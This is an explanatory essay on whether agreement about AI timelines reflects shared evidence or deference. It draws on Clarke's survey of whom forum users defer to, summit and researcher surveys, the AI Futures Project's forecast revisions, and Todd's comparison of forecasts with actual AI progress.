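Someone can repeat a forecast with all its conditions and still add no evidence for it. In October 2022, Sam Clarke argued in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* that much of the talk about AI timelines was repetition of this kind. It had become fashionable to ask people for their timelines and to have an answer ready, but Clarke suspected that few of those who answered had formed their own view. If so, people were treating one another's dates as independent when "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people".

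Clarke expected several kinds of harm. People would be too sure of their dates and too slow to change them. The community might think it had more or less settled the question because it kept hearing the same answers. Friends who mostly talked to each other would drift toward the same date for no good reason. People who never said whom they deferred to would never have to ask whether they were deferring sensibly.

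It takes surprisingly little overlap to make a large community worth only ten people. Suppose *n* forecasters make errors of about the same size, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the two always err together. The average of their forecasts is then as reliable as the average of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent forecasters. For 91 forecasters, that comes to about nine if *r* is 0.1, three if it is 0.3 and two if it is 0.5. Clarke could therefore be right even if most people did most of their own thinking. But errors can match because people copied each other or because they all read the same misleading graph, and the formula gives the same answer in both cases. Showing that a community is worth only ten forecasters would not show that anyone had copied.

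### Whom forum users say they follow

Clarke asked readers to name the three people or sources they deferred to most on timelines, and 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum responded. The two most common answers were the respondents' own independent impressions and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other answer (Clarke, 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*). Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated in her "bio anchors" report when computers would be powerful enough for transformative AI by comparing them with brains. Next came Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about advanced AI. Respondents named each of these four about twice as often as anyone below them.

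Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the bio anchors report into one cluster around Open Philanthropy because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. A respondent who named all three people might feel well advised by three experts while relying largely on one line of reasoning, much like the readers who saw four articles citing the same economist.

The results only partly support Clarke's suspicion. Five outside names dominated the answers, but Clarke commented under the results that the names were more varied than expected and that more people than expected had named themselves. Clarke knew the community well and was already worried about concentration, so this surprise is a small sign that people inside it may overestimate how uniform it is.

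There may still be more deference than the answers show. The survey recorded only whom respondents deferred to directly, and Clarke suspected that some of the less popular people they named defer to the popular ones. Having an independent view also carries prestige in these circles. One commenter suggested that the results show whom people *claim* to defer to, and that this could happen even in an anonymous survey because people don't like admitting to themselves that they have no view. Respondents also volunteered, did not say how much weight they gave each person, and had to decide for themselves how much they must have read for an impression to count as independent.

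That last decision is hard. A commenter on the original post pointed out that someone who hears "AI is so many years away, for these technical reasons" may feel persuaded by the reasons while in fact trusting the speaker. The speaker may also not know the counterarguments, or may not mention them. Clarke admitted making this mistake many times, and some of the people who named themselves in the survey had probably made it too.

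Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, described the opposite habit, "anti-deference". If a community dismisses Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI methods, its members might take his doubts as a reason to expect AGI even sooner. Their timelines would then also depend on someone else's opinion, but a survey that asks only whom they defer to would not detect this.

Clarke also concluded that a person who talked to many people about timelines could shift the community's beliefs more than expected. Respondents gave less weight than expected to surveys of AI researchers and to Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Clarke thought this was sensible, because many researchers give inconsistent answers and forecasting is not their job. But it means respondents relied more on a handful of prominent insiders than on large groups outside the community.

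These answers date from the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the ranking may have changed a great deal, but the dilemma behind it remains. A newer LessWrong post, *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, asks why anybody should adjust a sensible average of expert forecasts when cleverer people have already tried. It answers that deferring well requires serious thought about AI, so deferring and thinking for oneself are less distinct than they seem.

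### What deference did to one forecast

The commenter on Ord's essay tries to state the probabilities they held before deferring to others, but finds them hard to separate out. Kokotajlo has managed this for one number in a forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead in August 2026, describes a simple way to forecast when an automated coder will arrive. The method uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, so the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings.

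Surveys of Anthropic employees implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used five months instead, "partly deferring" to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, who both thought the true figure was longer. The automated coder arrives in May 2028 with a five-month doubling time, but would arrive in about November 2027 with a 3.6-month one. Deference therefore made the date up to six months later in this calculation. Kokotajlo also said whom he was deferring to and about what, as Clarke had asked people to do.

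The three forecasters share a model and write together, but they did not simply adopt one another's conclusions. In August, their overall medians for the automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They differed even more about how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

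### How much AI safety leaders agree

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees when they expected AGI. They defined it as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had adopted it. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to share their answers publicly.

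The median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. 22% of respondents gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and 73% gave it at least that chance by 2035. "AGI by 2030" was therefore a minority forecast even among these leaders, and anyone who repeated it that spring as the view of AI safety people was wrong about most of them. The median year for a 25% chance was 2030. Some respondents said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had excluded physical work, and one said the difference would be one to three years.

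Several groups have answered similar questions, although the definitions differ.

| Group | Date | What AI would be able to do | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees (59) | February 2026 | Over 90% of jobs in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | More than 69 years after 2047 |

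The last two rows come from the same survey, in which AI Impacts asked some researchers about tasks and others about occupations. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the second milestone should not come decades after the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the gap to wording. The 14-year gap between the summit's median and the researchers' earlier date is small by comparison, so wording might explain some of it too. AI's rapid progress between the two surveys probably explains more.

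The spread of answers is more informative than the medians. The middle half of the researchers' dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to after 2120, compared with a span of five years at the summit. Newer surveys of other experts also found wide disagreement. In a 2025 survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the same review describes, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reported that the Council's foreign policy experts disagreed on almost everything about AI in 2035.

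AI safety leaders agree with one another more closely than members of these groups do, but their agreement doesn't imply certainty. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. Forecasters can give similar medians because they have read the same evidence, while each remains very unsure of the date.

The same 59 people put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from AI or other threats, anywhere from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. If they adopted each other's conclusions wholesale, their answers about risk should have been closer too. Public measurements of AI progress give everyone similar evidence for estimating a date, but nothing comparable exists for the chance of catastrophe. The contrast therefore mildly favours shared evidence over copying as the reason their timelines agree. It is not stronger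 evidence because some respondents disagreed about what counts as disempowerment, and people may also mention dates more often than risks.

Dates also vary between neighbouring groups. In informal polls, the median date for AGI was 2035 among Effective Altruism Forum readers and 2030 among LessWrong readers. Clarke had worried about subgroups like this, whose members converge because they mostly talk to each other. However, LessWrong readers did not expect everything sooner, since they put the singularity slightly later, at 2040 compared with 2038 or 2039 for Effective Altruism Forum readers.

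One commenter called the summit results an echo chamber. The commenter said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, given them memos by central figures in the same circle, polled them, and then reported the results as the views of the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had mostly decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading the memos. The complaint was mainly about priorities, such as how much to spend on preventing people from using AI to seize power, but the same process could produce agreement on timelines.

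If the summit's organisers had also asked each participant to guess the group's median forecast, they could have compared the perceived consensus with the real one. Guesses clustered around 2029 or 2030 would have shown that even leaders think their peers expect AGI sooner than those peers actually do.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) discussed threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other, but the two groups' views barely converged. Participants' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered zero. The lack of convergence is evidence against the idea that people generally adopt whatever view they hear argued most often. It is weaker evidence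 about a community whose members already trust each other, because the tournament brought together two groups with different habits of thought.

### Why the forecasters changed their dates

The AI Futures Project publishes reasons for its revisions, so its record is a better test than a single survey. The table shows how its two best-known members changed their forecasts. The milestones differ between rows, so the dates are comparable only within a row.

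| Period | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to January 2026 | AGI: 2028, then end of 2030 | AGI: 2031, then start of 2035 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January to April 2026 | Automated coder: late 2029, then mid-2028 | Automated coder: early 2032, then mid-2030 | METR's measurements, new models, some weight on other researchers' opinions |
| August 2026 | Automated coder: November 2027 | Automated coder: January 2030 | Little change overall; new methods using uplift and revenue |
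| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 | METR's report on faster progress |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their team's scenario. The best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. By July 2026, further data had raised the overall estimate to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%.

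In April, Kokotajlo and his colleague Lifland said the length of coding task AI can complete was doubling faster than they had thought. Both had assumed it doubled every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of what an automated coder would need, from succeeding 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years to succeeding as often on tasks that take one year.

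The last reason Kokotajlo and colleagues gave was that some researchers they respected at AI companies kept predicting that AI would soon automate AI research, earlier than Kokotajlo and colleagues expected. They gave this a little weight, noting that many other researchers had longer timelines. They argued that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in its favour. People at the companies may also have seen models that outsiders have not. Deferring to them is therefore reasonable up to a point, provided that they did not get their dates from the AI Futures Project.

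Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates by years in one direction and then in the other, each time naming measurements that had surprised them. These revisions are evidence that the forecasters themselves were not double counting, since people who double count hardly react to contrary evidence.

In November, all the forecasters moved their forecasts toward the same year after one report. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues used these estimates to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of a factor that high by November at less than 4%.

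They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several simple extrapolations and a version of their full model restricted to match METR's estimate. The results ran from February 2027 to mid-2028. Although these results are close, they should count as coming from far fewer sources than there are methods, because most of the methods start from METR's estimate, which is itself about Anthropic, or from figures that Anthropic or its employees reported. METR also said that it would not be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as the historical rate. Taking AI's share of the speed-up as 2 to the power 0.8 gives the factor of 1.7. The same calculation with 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, gives about 1.2, which would be much less surprising.

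### Why new data does not settle the matter

People who change their timelines after a new measurement may be responding to the evidence or copying someone else's forecast. Suppose that 50 forum users move their medians to 2027 in the week after METR's report. They might all have read the report and drawn similar conclusions, or one respected forecaster might have read it and the other 49 might have followed. In both cases, 50 people move in the same direction soon after the report and cite it as their reason. The followers may be sincere, because the forecaster's post cites the report and they remember the citation.

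A strict information cascade would look similar too, since even a weak public report can reverse one. The timing of a revision is more useful evidence than the revision itself. Anyone who revised their forecast after METR's report but before the AI Futures Project published its update on 10 November cannot have copied that update. A later correction would also distinguish people who relied on METR's estimate from people who followed another forecaster. If METR withdrew the estimate, the first group should reconsider at once, while the second would wait for the forecaster they trusted.

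Forecasts outside the AI safety community have moved as well. The average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from roughly 50 years to roughly five over about five years. Surveyed AI researchers' timelines became about 30% shorter between 2022 and 2023. Since 2023, Kokotajlo has moved his forecast for AI that can replace nearly all remote workers later, while Ege Erdil, a prominent defender of long timelines, has moved his earlier. If people were only copying their own side, these two would have had little reason to move toward each other. But they know each other's work, so some of this movement could be deference to each other.

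### Selection and incentives

Sceptics of short timelines have a simpler explanation for agreement in AI safety. They say that people who expect AGI late seldom join the field. Similar selection affects other fields. A commenter on Clarke's post noted that about 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean toward belief in God, compared with 16% of all respondents to a survey of philosophers. Few people would take the first figure as strong evidence that God exists, because believers are more likely to choose the subject.

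*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large such a difference can be. Before a talk at Harvard University, the median audience member put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment at between 40% and 60%. The median was 5% among 1,321 AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023. The talk cannot have caused this gap. Some of it may have arisen because the audience answered a slightly different question, gave ranges instead of exact figures, and responded after more than two years of further AI progress. Audience members may also have picked up their views elsewhere before deciding to attend.

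Selection does not explain why Lifland's median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 by the end of 2024. One person's change is weak evidence about the rest of the field, and the summit survey can't show whether attendees' timelines also changed, because it did not record what they had believed before they entered the field.

Incentives are harder to test, because one would need to know what people say when they have nothing to gain. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that the AI company researchers they respect predicted early automation in private as well as in public. This is slight evidence that those researchers believed the dates they gave, although a private talk with a well-known forecaster also carries incentives. It does not rule out that working at an AI company makes people sincerely too optimistic.

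### Most forecasters expected too little

Sceptics often go further and argue that copying, selection and incentives have made short timelines too short. Benjamin Todd published the strongest reply so far, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, in October 2026. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers had accused him of believing company hype. In the reply, he compared various forecasts with 18 months of progress.

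| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
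| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders overestimated it slightly, and Todd thinks that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. People with a financial interest in short timelines were therefore more accurate than most people without one.

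The errors were smaller in 2025. Epoch AI compared median forecasts for that year with the results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Forecasters predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they predicted 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% when the result was 81%. Forecasters did not generally miss AI progress in 2025, but by autumn 2026 progress had exceeded most of their expectations.

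Todd's scoring is also a limited defence of short AGI timelines, because it covers test scores, revenue and particular achievements, and nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the date passes. He also notes that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. But sceptics who attributed short timelines to hype were also making a claim about the speed of progress, and that claim has done badly on the questions that can be checked so far.

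### Being right and being independent

None of this shows that the forecasters who did well reached their views independently. Suppose that ten people each have a 70% chance of being right about whether AI will pass some test this year. All ten will be right only about 3% of the time if they reason independently, but 70% of the time if nine of them copy the tenth. Copying makes a unanimous success about 25 times as likely, and a unanimous failure would point to copying even more strongly. In both cases the agreement suggests a common source, and the result shows only whether that source was right.

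Even then, the common source may be evidence that everyone can see. Superforecasters, AI researchers and the public all expected too little progress, and they are unlikely to have got their forecasts from one another. Todd suggests that forecasts were too low because AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and the fast one continued. Many people could have hedged in the same way independently, and they would all have underestimated progress.

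People can also copy a forecast that turns out to be correct. A commenter on Clarke's post recalled hearing more than a dozen people say in 2018 that AI was about to reach some threshold. When asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted were saying so. A couple of those smart people had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Almost nobody could or would explain the reasoning. AI did reach the threshold about a year later, but a listener who had counted a dozen separate opinions would still have overestimated the evidence for the forecast.
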